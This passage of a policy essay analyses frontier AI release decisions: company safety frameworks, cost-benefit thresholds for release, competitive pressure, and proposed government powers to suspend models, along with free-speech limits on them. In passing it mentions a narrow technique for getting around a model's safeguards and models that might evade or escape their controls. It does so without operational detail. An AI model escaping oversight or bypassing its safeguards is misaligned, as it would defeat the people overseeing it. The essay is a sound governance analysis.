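The policies also differ on publishing weights. OpenAI treats publication as a change that can require a new review, and plans to test such models after giving them the kind of further training an attacker could. Google recommends a level of security for the weights of dangerous models, but can depart from it if it decides that the benefits of publishing the weights outweigh the risks. Weighing the benefits against the risks is the right approach, but Google makes that judgment by itself.

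### Safeguards for dangers that nobody has confirmed

Since October 2024, Anthropic's policy had required an affirmative case that a new model was far enough from the threshold for dangerous capabilities. In May 2025, the company could not make that case for Claude Opus 4's capabilities related to weapons of mass destruction, but it had not established that the model had reached the threshold either. It released the model with its stronger "ASL-3" protections, which include filters that block weapons-related requests and tighter security for the model's weights.

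Eight days before the release, Anthropic had narrowed the security part of that standard so that it no longer covered sophisticated insiders. Given the timing, the company may have fitted the standard to what it could achieve. Its stated reason, which outsiders can at least assess, was that the main danger came from many users bypassing the safeguards, and that few employees would be able to steal the model.

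OpenAI faced a similar problem with GPT-6 Astra. On 7 August, it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that the unreleased model had reached the Critical level for cybersecurity. It paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security controls and began monitoring all the model's work as an agent for risky actions. According to its *Safety overview* (2026), OpenAI concluded that Astra did meet the Critical threshold and released it on 3 September. The company had said it would at first give only a group of testers access to the most advanced cybersecurity functions.

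The framework required OpenAI to halt development of such a model until it had specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. In August, OpenAI announced new controls and a pause on some of the work, but did not say whether the controls met that standard.

Being unable to rule out a danger can be a good reason to add safeguards, but it would be a poor reason to refuse a release, since nobody can rule out every danger. Suppose that in the worked example, safeguards would reduce the loss from 1,000 to 200, but would also reduce the benefit from 100 to 95 by blocking some harmless requests. They are worth adding if the probability of harm is above about 0.6%, because the 800 reduction in loss if the model is unsafe then outweighs the 5 reduction in benefit if it is safe, when each is weighted by its probability. With the safeguards, the committee should refuse the release only if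 the probability of harm is above about 32%, compared with 9.1% without them. A company should therefore require much less evidence of danger to add safeguards than to withhold a model, provided that the safeguards work.

### How the frameworks scored

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., December 2025) graded the policies of twelve companies against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34% and Cohere lowest at 8%, with a median of 18%. A company that copied the best practice of its peers on every criterion would have scored 54%. Much of the shortfall from full marks therefore did not depend on unsolved technical problems.

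All twelve companies scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would accept. Many used phrases such as "may consider" for important steps like pausing development. Seven scored zero on involving internal auditors, and only Anthropic described a senior risk officer's role in detail.

The percentages depend on the choice of criteria, which the researchers drew from a framework one of them helped to write. The researchers also graded whether a policy contained a commitment, not how good the commitment was or whether the company kept it. A company with a vague policy could be careful in practice, but outsiders could not predict what it would do, and nobody could show that it had broken a promise. The grades also predate the 2026 versions of Anthropic's and Google's policies.

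Stelling and colleagues were concerned that several companies measured risk relative to their competitors, which could allow the whole industry to lower its standards.

### The argument from rivals

The argument for measuring risk this way is that other companies will release similar models, so this release will add little risk, and the company can therefore justify a lower standard than it would need if it were alone.

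The first step of the argument, that rivals will soon match a model's abilities, is often correct. ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, thinks leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. But an attacker can't use today a model a rival will release in six months, and defenders can use those six months to fix their software. The rival's model may also have effective safeguards.

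How much risk another release adds depends heavily on those safeguards. Suppose each company's safeguards have a 5% chance of failing against a determined attacker, and that these failures are independent. A second model raises the attacker's chance of success from 5% to 9.75%, so it adds almost as much risk as the first. It would add nothing only if the rival's safeguards were certain to fail, or if the rival had published a similar model without safeguards.

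Google's framework treats a release as less likely to add much risk if a rival's equally dangerous model has less effective safeguards. But the rival's safeguards may still work most of the time. If they failed 6% of the time and Google's failed 5% of the time, independently of each other, Google's release would raise the chance of at least one failure by 4.7 percentage points.

Some risks do not depend on what attackers can get elsewhere. If a company's model might escape its controls, a rival's model with the same problem does not reduce that risk. Google's framework partly reflects this. It includes rivals' models among the factors for assessing safeguards against misuse, but not in the corresponding list for misalignment and automated AI research.

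The argument also tends to overlook that a rival's model reduces the benefit of another release. Suppose a similar model is already available, and this cuts both the benefit and the loss from the new one by 90%, to 10 and 100. The decision threshold is still 9.1% (10/110). The company can accept a higher probability of harm only if attackers have better substitutes than ordinary users do. That may sometimes be true, and at Commey's illustrative rates well-resourced attackers find substitutes first. But a company is badly placed to judge this, because it counts a customer won from a rival as a full gain even though society gains little.

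Even if a release would add little risk, the company should not accept weaker evidence. It has to show that the rival's model is as dangerous as its own and as easy to misuse, which requires testing the rival's model.

Added risk is still the right measure for a single release, since the company can change only the risk it adds. Absolute risk, the total danger from a model regardless of what others do, matters for judging whether the industry is taking too much risk. A company that reported only its added risk could truthfully call each of its releases safe while the total risk became intolerable.

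### When every company expects the others to release

If the model in the worked example has a 12% chance of being unsafe, releasing it is worth −32 to society. Suppose two companies have such a model, and a second release would add 5 in expected benefits and 2 in expected harm. A company that is sure its rival will release can correctly calculate that its own release adds 3. If both companies reason this way, both release, and the total is −29 instead of the 0 society would have had if both had waited.

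Each company is right about its own contribution, but each has treated the other's decision as fixed, although each is releasing only because it expects the other to. The argument from rivals is sounder when a rival has already released its model or would do so whatever anyone else did. A company that relies on the argument should therefore have evidence about that particular rival, and should ask whether the rival would wait if others did.

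### OpenAI's clause and Anthropic's revision

In April 2025, OpenAI added a clause that allows it to lower its safeguards if another developer has released a High or Critical system without comparable protection. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm this. It must also judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, announce the change publicly, and keep its own safeguards stronger than the rival's. Fortune (2025) described the clause more broadly, reporting that OpenAI would now consider releasing a model with "critical risk" if a competitor had already released a similar one, whereas it had previously refused to release anything above "medium risk".

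This avoids the problem of two companies releasing because each predicts that the other will. The last condition also prevents a race to have the weakest safeguards, although the most careless developer could still lower everyone else's standard almost to its own. However, another provision in the framework weakens the clause. When OpenAI's safety group makes an ordinary decision about whether safeguards are sufficient, it also considers the baseline risk from other companies' models. Rivals could therefore influence a decision without OpenAI formally adjusting its requirements or announcing a change.

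Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) described a commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep the risk acceptable. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the company had originally promised to pause if it could not put those measures in place in time. In February 2026, a new policy replaced this promise with separate lists of what Anthropic plans to do by itself and what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic says it cannot commit to following the industry list unilaterally.

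Anthropic describes this change as a response to a collective action problem. It argues that if a careful developer paused while others went ahead, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. Qi (2026), in *Optimal Release Timing of AI Systems*, quotes Anthropic's chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, as saying that unilateral restraint "wouldn't actually help anyone" if rival labs continued to advance. Qi regards the change as a predictable result of competition.

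Anthropic's concern is reasonable, because a pause that only gave the market to a reckless competitor could make people less safe. But the company acknowledges that this has not happened yet. It could have kept its commitment and added an exception for a confirmed release by a less careful rival, as OpenAI did. The value of staying at the frontier is also hard to check. A company can say of almost any release that it needs the revenue and influence to make AI safer, and this argument gets stronger as its rivals get more dangerous.

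The policy contains some protection against this. If Anthropic justifies going ahead partly by pointing to rivals when the industry's total risk is high, it must publish its comparison with them, the benefits it expects, and what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. If the argument plays a major role, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must join the chief executive in approving the risk report. Anthropic also promises to acknowledge when a model poses a significant absolute risk, even if the model adds little to the total.

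Anthropic made two firm promises to delay. If it has a clear lead, it will wait until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. If it has strong evidence that all its relevant competitors can make such an argument, it will wait until its own protections are at least as good as theirs. Both promises apply only to "highly capable" models, which the policy defines as those that cross its threshold for automating AI research. A model that could help design a new biological weapon, but could not automate research, would not trigger either promise. The second promise also would not apply if even one relevant competitor could not make such an argument. The company says it would strongly consider pausing in other cases too, but at its own discretion.

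### Why competition brings releases forward

Qi models two companies that are each developing an AI system. Their systems improve with time, but more slowly as they approach perfection, and the harm from releasing them falls. The first company to release wins the larger share of the market. Each company's payoff is

e^(−rt) × value of the model at time t × market share

where r is the rate at which the company discounts future income. Waiting improves the model but postpones the income and risks coming second.

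Suppose r is 10% a year and development closes about 63% of the remaining gap to a perfect model each year. A company with no rival would release after about 2.4 years. A planner who also counted harm to the public, modeled here as the square of the remaining gap, would wait about 2.6 years.

Now suppose there are two companies, and the first to release gets 60% of the market. Releasing first after 0.72 years is worth as much to a company as releasing second, with a better model, after 2.4 years. At any date later than 0.72 years, each company would gain by releasing just before the other, so the first release comes at 0.72 years, or less than nine months. The model is then only 51% of the way to perfection, compared with 93% at the date the planner would choose. If the first company gets 75% of the market, the first release comes after little more than three months.

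A regulator could prevent this by forbidding any release until the model reaches the quality the planner would want. Neither company could then gain by releasing early. The regulator would need to measure that quality, and Qi accepts that a standard nobody can define precisely may become just another delay.

Qi argues that a mandatory waiting period would backfire, but this does not seem to follow from the payoffs Qi assumes. The argument is that a company has to stop improving its model when it submits it for review, so with a three-month wait it would finish three months earlier to keep its launch date. In Qi's example, it would release a model only 37% of the way to perfection. But if both companies must wait three months, the rule delays their income equally and doesn't change how going first compares with coming second. They should therefore finish when they would have without the rule,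 and release the same models three months later.

A waiting period could backfire in the way Qi describes if it applied to one company but not to its rival. The regulated company would then have to submit an unfinished model to match the rival's launch date. If the period applied to both, it would help only if somebody used it to test the models, like any other delay.

The model also assumes that a better system is safer. This may be true of faults such as bad medical advice, but Moonshot found that extra training made Kimi K3.1 Pro much better at hacking. For such dangers, more time helps only if the company spends it on safeguards.

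Qi finds that voluntary commitments can also lead to later releases if companies can see each other's actions and detect broken promises. A company therefore has a reason to announce its delays even when no policy requires it to.

### Anthropic's two delays of November 2026

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) announced on 30 November 2026 that Anthropic had slowed some of its own work, and he proposed principles for AI legislation. One of the delays affects finished models, and another affects a model that the company has not begun to train.

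Anthropic has paused the general release of new frontier models until it improves its misuse classifiers, the automated filters that detect dangerous requests and answers. This pause has no fixed length. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) quotes Amodei's essay, in which he wrote that the classifiers were "not yet at the standard that we believe more capable models require".

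The company has also postponed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that the company wanted time mainly to secure the model's weights and improve its alignment. Amodei said that no security incident had prompted the decision, and that he would extend the delay if progress was too slow. ABC News and Lotz both make clear that the six weeks apply to pretraining, although Johnson's article applies them to the public release.

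The pause in releases resembles the rule that Anthropic removed from its policy in February. The company judged its safeguards inadequate and held back the models, although its competitors were only months behind and it had made no unconditional promise to pause. It also limited internal use of one frontier model while it strengthened monitoring. These decisions are hard to reconcile with Kaplan's remark that acting alone would not help anyone.

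Amodei replies that a company can influence its rivals by example. He calls this a "Race to the Top" and says that when recruits tell other companies they chose Anthropic for a particular safety practice, those companies become more interested in it. His evidence is his own experience, and he has an interest in the conclusion. If he is right, though, a company cannot treat its rivals' behaviour as fixed, and the argument from rivals is much weaker. Amodei still uses a version of that argument against stopping AI development altogether, since he thinks authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first.

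The commercial cost of the training delay is uncertain. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in such a close race, but Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day he announced the delay. Other news may have contributed to the rise, so it shows only that the price did not collapse immediately after the announcement.

Competitors can easily see whether Anthropic has released a new model, but not whether it has started pretraining one. To match the training delay, they need some way to confirm it. Anthropic has given outside evaluators, including METR, access similar to its employees', and these evaluators could confirm the delay if the company let them publish what they saw.

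## Government power to stop a release

Anthropic's November delays were voluntary, and it could end them at any time. In June 2026, however, the American government ordered it to cut off access to two models it had just released. Lawmakers, companies and campaigners have since proposed more regular procedures for stopping a release. They disagree about how much danger the government should have to show, who should check the evidence, and how quickly.

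### A voluntary review

On 2 June 2026, President Donald Trump signed Executive Order 14409, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). It gave officials 60 days to create a classified test of AI models' hacking ability and to set the level at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency decides which models qualify. Officials also had to design a voluntary framework in which a developer gives the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. The government helps to choose those partners.

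The order does not authorise mandatory licensing or clearance, which mattered to the industry. Some feared that the voluntary review in the draft could become licensing in practice. According to Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, the White House cancelled an earlier signing ceremony a few hours before it was due to start, reportedly after technology leaders objected. The final order shortened the access period from the 90 days in the draft.

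As a release standard, the order is narrow because it covers only hacking. A model that could help make a pathogen but was poor at cyberattacks would fall outside it. The order also sets no limit on how long a model may stay with trusted partners before its public release.

The White House announced in early August that its AI framework was complete. Constantin (2026) reported in *The White House says its AI framework is done* that the tests and thresholds were classified, and that the White House would not publish the framework although it was unclassified. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had reviewed a draft, but open-source developers had largely missed that preview, according to Stan (2026) in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*. A coalition from the left and right wanted the White House to publish the text. It was still unpublished on 13 October, and Adam Conner (2026)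 wrote in *The Many Open Questions* that outsiders did not know, among other things, which models it covered.

Officials have good reason to keep the test questions secret, since developers could train their models on them, but that reason does not apply to the procedure. A developer needs to know who decides, how long the decision takes and what evidence would end a delay, and none of this would help an attacker.

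*White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost 'open' models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) reported in August that the White House's plan for vetting AI would exempt lower-cost open models. Such an exemption would spare small developers an expensive review. But a model's cost is a poor guide to its danger, as DeepSeek's cheaply trained model showed. The exemption would be safer if officials could still test a cheap model that performed unusually well.

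### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 12 June, three days after Anthropic released Fable 5, the Commerce Department ordered the company to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company had to switch off both models for every customer to be sure of complying. The law firm Greenberg Traurig described the directive as the first known American use of export controls of this kind.

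The government's letter gave no details of its security concern. Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a way around Fable's safeguards, but said it had received only verbal evidence of a narrow technique, which involved asking the model to read a particular body of code and fix any flaws. In a demonstration that Anthropic reviewed, the technique found a few minor, known flaws. Anthropic said other public models could find them too.

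Anthropic objected that if a narrow bypass were enough to justify a recall, developers would essentially have to stop releasing new models. This argument is strong because the UK AI Security Institute has found some form of bypass in every system it has tested, so finding a narrow one hardly helps distinguish an unsafe model from a safe one. If other models can find the same flaws, the added risk is also small. But Anthropic was describing the evidence against its own product. The government may have known more than it shared, and a narrow technique may help attackers find a broader one.

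Even weak evidence can justify a short suspension if the time is used to investigate. In the worked example, suppose that suspending a hosted model for a few weeks loses 1 of the 100 units of benefit, and that an investigation would establish whether the model is unsafe. The suspension is then worthwhile if the probability of harm is above about 0.1%. The government would need much stronger evidence to withdraw the model permanently. When it suspends a model, it should explain what it is investigating and what would end the suspension.

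The controls lasted 18 days. On 30 June Anthropic announced in a notice, reproduced by the programmer Simon Willison (2026), that the Commerce Department had lifted them. The notice gave no reason, so readers could not tell from it whether Anthropic had improved the safeguards or the government had changed its mind.

### Customer-by-customer approval of GPT-5.6

OpenAI had planned to release GPT-5.6 to everyone at once. At the government's request, it instead began on 26 June with a small group of partners. The Information reported that Sam Altman told staff in a memo that the government would be "approving access customer by customer". The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) did more testing, and OpenAI made the model generally available on 9 July.

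Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6* (2026) quoted a source who said the government had given OpenAI a green light. A White House official replied that "no such permission is required or granted" and that companies alone decide when to release their models. Both accounts may be accurate, since OpenAI may have been legally free to refuse the request but had just seen the government force a competitor's models off the market.

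In *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, an article for the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, Conner argues that this amounts to licensing. He accepts that the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate and that a president may need a temporary power to restrict a dangerous model. His main objection is that secret rules make favouritism hard to detect. For example, officials could give only one political party early access to a powerful model before an election. The government was already in a legal dispute with Anthropic over defence work, which gave outsiders a reason to question its motives.

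Nobody outside the process could tell how likely or how severe a harm had to be before officials would act. The GPT-5.6 review was also hard to challenge because it was voluntary. If OpenAI did not need permission, officials had not refused permission, and a court would have had no clear decision to review. The executive order does not give anyone a right to sue under it.

### The FRONTIER Act

On 23 July Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, proposed the *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), or H.R. 9925, which would give the government an explicit power to stop a release. The bill would apply to models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Its five original cosponsors included members of both parties, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026).

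The bill defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in one incident. The incident must involve the model helping with a weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading control. OpenAI's definition of severe harm sets a much higher threshold.

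Under the bill, the largest developers must hire a licensed outside organisation to judge whether their safeguards are "acceptable". As in the cost-benefit threshold, safeguards are acceptable if the model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, taking into account the probability and size of both. The definition does not specify whose benefits count, so an assessor might include revenue that a developer merely takes from its rivals.

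Section 8 gives the Secretary of Commerce a separate emergency power to suspend or restrict a model's development, deployment or internal use on finding that it presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". A model could fail the outside assessment without meeting this test if its risk is not imminent. Because the Secretary does not have to consider benefits, a model could also meet the test even if its expected benefits were greater than its risks.

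The Secretary would first issue a provisional order, which requires only a preliminary determination. The developer would normally get notice and a chance to fix the problem beforehand, unless the danger was too close to allow it. The order must describe the risk, the restrictions and the conditions for lifting them, and it lapses within 45 days. The developer has ten days to request a hearing, and the Secretary must then hold it and decide within 30 days. At the hearing the Secretary must show that "adequate evidence" supports the order, but the bill does not specify how much evidence is adequate. The Secretary may choose the hearing officer, so the department that issued the order would also judge it.

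To continue the restriction, the Secretary must issue a final order with a written finding of the facts and reasons. A final order lasts 90 days, and the Secretary can renew it repeatedly, with a new finding each time. The developer can challenge a final order in the federal district court in Washington. The judge may overturn it if it is arbitrary or unlawful, a standard that usually leaves technical judgments to the agency. Before the final order, the developer can go to court only to argue that section 8 or the Secretary's authority is unconstitutional. The developer could therefore lose 45 days before any judge considered the evidence of danger.

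If a developer violated an order or was about to, the bill would let the Attorney General get an injunction without the usual proof of irreparable harm. *Starbucks v. McKinney* leaves such exceptions to Congress.

Section 8 would also be the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. If it had been law in June and the government had cited such a risk, Anthropic would have received a written basis for the order and conditions for ending it. The minor flaws in the demonstration would have been weak support for a finding of imminent risk of 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. But a president who gave a different reason, such as keeping technology from a foreign rival, might still be able to use export controls.

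### A court within 72 hours

Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group, would involve a judge much sooner. Under its August 2026 blueprint, *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, designated senior officials could immediately halt a model's development, internal use or release. The order would lapse after 72 hours unless the government asked a court to extend it. It would then stay in force while the court considered the case, but only for a fixed period. The court should uphold the order only on "substantial evidence of present or imminent severe harm".

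In American administrative law, "substantial evidence" usually means enough evidence for a reasonable person to accept a conclusion, which can be true even when the conclusion is less than 50% likely. If ARI uses the phrase this way, its standard of proof may be close to the FRONTIER Act's. The larger difference is that an independent judge would weigh the evidence within days or weeks.

Three days is very little time to prepare a technical case, and officials who expect to lose may hesitate to act. ARI's plan reduces this problem by having government examiners test models and inspect developers' safety practices from the start, so officials would often have evidence before an emergency began.

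Developers would also have to state in advance what would make them stop. In an ordinary dispute with the regulator over whether a safeguard was adequate, ARI would have the developer halt further development or deployment until the dispute was resolved. In an emergency, the government would have to justify its order.

### Tests before release

The leaders of Anthropic and OpenAI both support mandatory testing of the most capable models, but they disagree about what should happen after a bad result.

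Two days before the government's order against his company, Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposed rules like those for aircraft. Qualified third parties would test models above a computing threshold for risks from cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research. The government could block a model that presented "unacceptable risks" in those areas, with protections against political favouritism and arbitrary decisions.

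Amodei's essay leaves unclear who bears the burden of proof. He writes that the government should block models that do not meet high standards of safety, which suggests that developers must show that their models meet those standards. He also writes that the government should be able to block models after a finding of unacceptable risk, which suggests that someone must first show that a model is dangerous. When tests are inconclusive, the first rule would stop the release and the second would allow it.

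OpenAI's plan, published on 2 June, would require CAISI to evaluate the most capable models before public release. CAISI could recommend changes but not block a model. The developer would decide whether to release it, and would have to publish CAISI's findings and its own response. If CAISI missed its deadline, the developer could release the model without penalty.

In *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a commentary for the Institute for Security and Technology, Fatima Faisal Khan (2026) concludes that such an evaluation is closer to advice than to a test a model must pass before release. OpenAI would keep developers liable for severe harm, but Khan points out that liability does not undo a catastrophe. She also objects that the requirement would be weakest when CAISI was busiest. She does see an advantage in not giving one government office the power to censor releases.

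Suppose developers submit the 100 models from the earlier example, ten of them dangerous, and CAISI misses the deadline for 40 of them. Even if its tests are perfect and developers always follow its advice, about four dangerous models will be released without a review, a loss of 4,000 at 1,000 units each. Giving CAISI more time for those 40 reviews would instead delay about 36 safe models, a loss of 360 at 10 units each. Khan suggests a time-limited extension, which would also prevent CAISI from blocking a model by never finishing its review.

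The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, leaves the first decision about release to the developer. Companies that sign it must define criteria for acceptable risk, normally measurable tiers based on what a model can do, and add a safety margin for uncertainty in their tests and safeguards. They may develop, release or use a model only if they judge its systemic risks acceptable. Because each company chooses its own criteria, two companies could reach different decisions from the same test results. Under the EU's AI Act, the European Commission can also request that a company restrict or recall a model, and can fine it for refusing.

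| Plan | Trigger | Who must prove | Standard of proof | Duration | Review | If the reviewer runs out of time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Executive Order 14409** | No power to stop a release; classified cyber threshold for voluntary review | Nobody | None for a release | Up to 30 days before partners get access | No right to sue under the order | Developer may release |
| **FRONTIER Act, section 8** | Imminent catastrophic risk | Secretary of Commerce | "Adequate evidence" at the hearing | Up to 45 days, then renewable periods of 90 days | Department hearing, then court after a final order | Order lapses |
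| **ARI's blueprint** | Present or imminent severe harm | Government | Substantial evidence | 72 hours, or longer if the government goes to court | Court, with appeal | Order lapses |
| **Amodei's essay** | Unacceptable risk in four areas | Unclear | Not specified | Not specified | Third-party assessment; no appeal specified | Not specified |
| **OpenAI's plan** | None; CAISI only advises | Nobody | None for a release | Until the evaluation or its deadline | Published findings and later liability | Developer may release |
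| **EU Code of Practice** | Developer judges a systemic risk unacceptable | Developer | Its own criteria plus a safety margin | Until it judges the risk acceptable | European Commission can intervene under the AI Act | No prior approval to wait for |

Every American plan that sets a review deadline lets the developer release the model if the reviewer misses the deadline. This is much riskier for published weights than for a hosted model.

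### When imminence comes too late

Suppose a developer plans to publish a model's weights tomorrow. Officials estimate a 12% chance that the model would enable someone to make a pathogen, but an attacker would need about a year to obtain the materials and learn the laboratory work. The harm is not imminent, but officials can prevent downloads only by acting before the release. An order issued once an attack is imminent would do little good, because under section 8 it would bind the developer, its affiliates and successors, and anyone who knowingly acted with them, but not strangers who had already downloaded the weights.

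ARI's standard would probably fail in this case because the court would need evidence of present or imminent harm. Officials could issue the initial order on the looser ground that the model "risks causing" severe harm, so they might stop the publication for a few days and then lose in court.

The FRONTIER Act's definitions could make it work better. The Act defines an imminent catastrophic risk as "a present or impending catastrophic risk", and a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk of mass harm. Read literally, this requires only the risk to be present or impending. The harm could be a year away, so publishing a dangerous model's weights tomorrow would qualify. A judge might still give "imminent" its ordinary meaning. If courts adopted the literal reading, the word would hardly limit the Secretary, because almost any dangerous release creates a risk as soon as it happens.

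Legislators could instead let officials use the emergency power only if they show that the expected harm outweighs the benefits, as in the bill's definition of acceptable safeguards, and that waiting would remove their means of preventing it. A plan to publish dangerous weights would usually meet the second condition. A hosted release would meet it only for harms that nobody could stop in time, such as those from a leaked pathogen design.

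The time limits would also need to account for what happens when an order expires. Under ARI's plan, an order against publishing weights could lapse because a court was slow, and the developer could then publish them before the judge ruled. Keeping such orders in force until the ruling would prevent this, but the court would need to hear these cases quickly because a developer with a safe model could lose valuable time.

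### Free speech and prior restraint

An order that keeps a developer from publishing anything until a judge rules may conflict with American free-speech law. It could be a prior restraint, a government restriction on speech before it takes place, which courts usually presume is unconstitutional. In *Governing AI R&D*, Mark and Scher (2025) examine whether this presumption would prevent the government from blocking AI models. They support restrictions on dangerous models and conclude that courts would probably allow a licensing system.

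One argument is that the First Amendment, which protects free speech, probably does not cover a model's weights. In a case about encryption software, an appeals court distinguished code that communicates ideas to people from object code, which only instructs a machine. Weights, which are billions of numbers, resemble object code because people do not read them to learn an author's ideas. The algorithms that engineers write to train a model, and the text that people produce with it, are more likely to count as speech. But the Supreme Court has not ruled on whether software is speech. Opponents could argue that a language model exists to produce expression, so blocking the release of its weights also blocks speech.

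If weights are speech, a direct ban on publishing them would face a very strict test. In the Pentagon Papers case of 1971, the Supreme Court refused to stop newspapers from printing a secret government study of the Vietnam War. Mark and Scher read the case as requiring the government to show that publication "will surely result in direct, immediate, and irreparable damage". A 12% risk would fail this test, as would a 90% risk of an attack a year later.

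In 1979, a judge stopped a magazine, *The Progressive*, from publishing an article about the design of the hydrogen bomb. The government dropped the case after a newspaper published similar information. An order against releasing one model's weights could become pointless in the same way if another developer published an equally dangerous model.

Courts are more willing to accept licensing systems, which do not ban speech outright. Mark and Scher list four safeguards that such a system needs: clear standards, a prompt decision, access to a court, and a burden on the government to justify a refusal. The government's handling of GPT-5.6 would fall well short of these safeguards, since the government kept its standards secret and denied having made any decision. The FRONTIER Act sets deadlines and puts the burden on the Secretary, but a court could not review the evidence for up to 45 days.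 ARI's plan comes closer, because officials would have to go to court within three days. The Supreme Court imposed a similar duty on film censors in 1965, requiring them to approve a film promptly or seek a court order against it.

A licensing rule that targets particular content, such as instructions for making weapons, must also serve a compelling interest and restrict no more speech than necessary. Mark and Scher think that preventing AI-assisted biological attacks could qualify. In *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), the Supreme Court let the government ban training terrorist groups in peaceful conflict resolution, without requiring proof that the groups were about to attack. The case suggests a licensing law could address serious future harms that would not satisfy the Pentagon Papers test.

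If model weights are speech, courts might strike down a rule that bars their release until the developer shows they are safe, because the burden of justifying the restriction would fall on the government. A law would be easier to defend if it made developers run specified tests and hand over all the results, then required the government to justify any refusal. The government would still have to persuade a judge, but it could use evidence that only the developer would otherwise have had.
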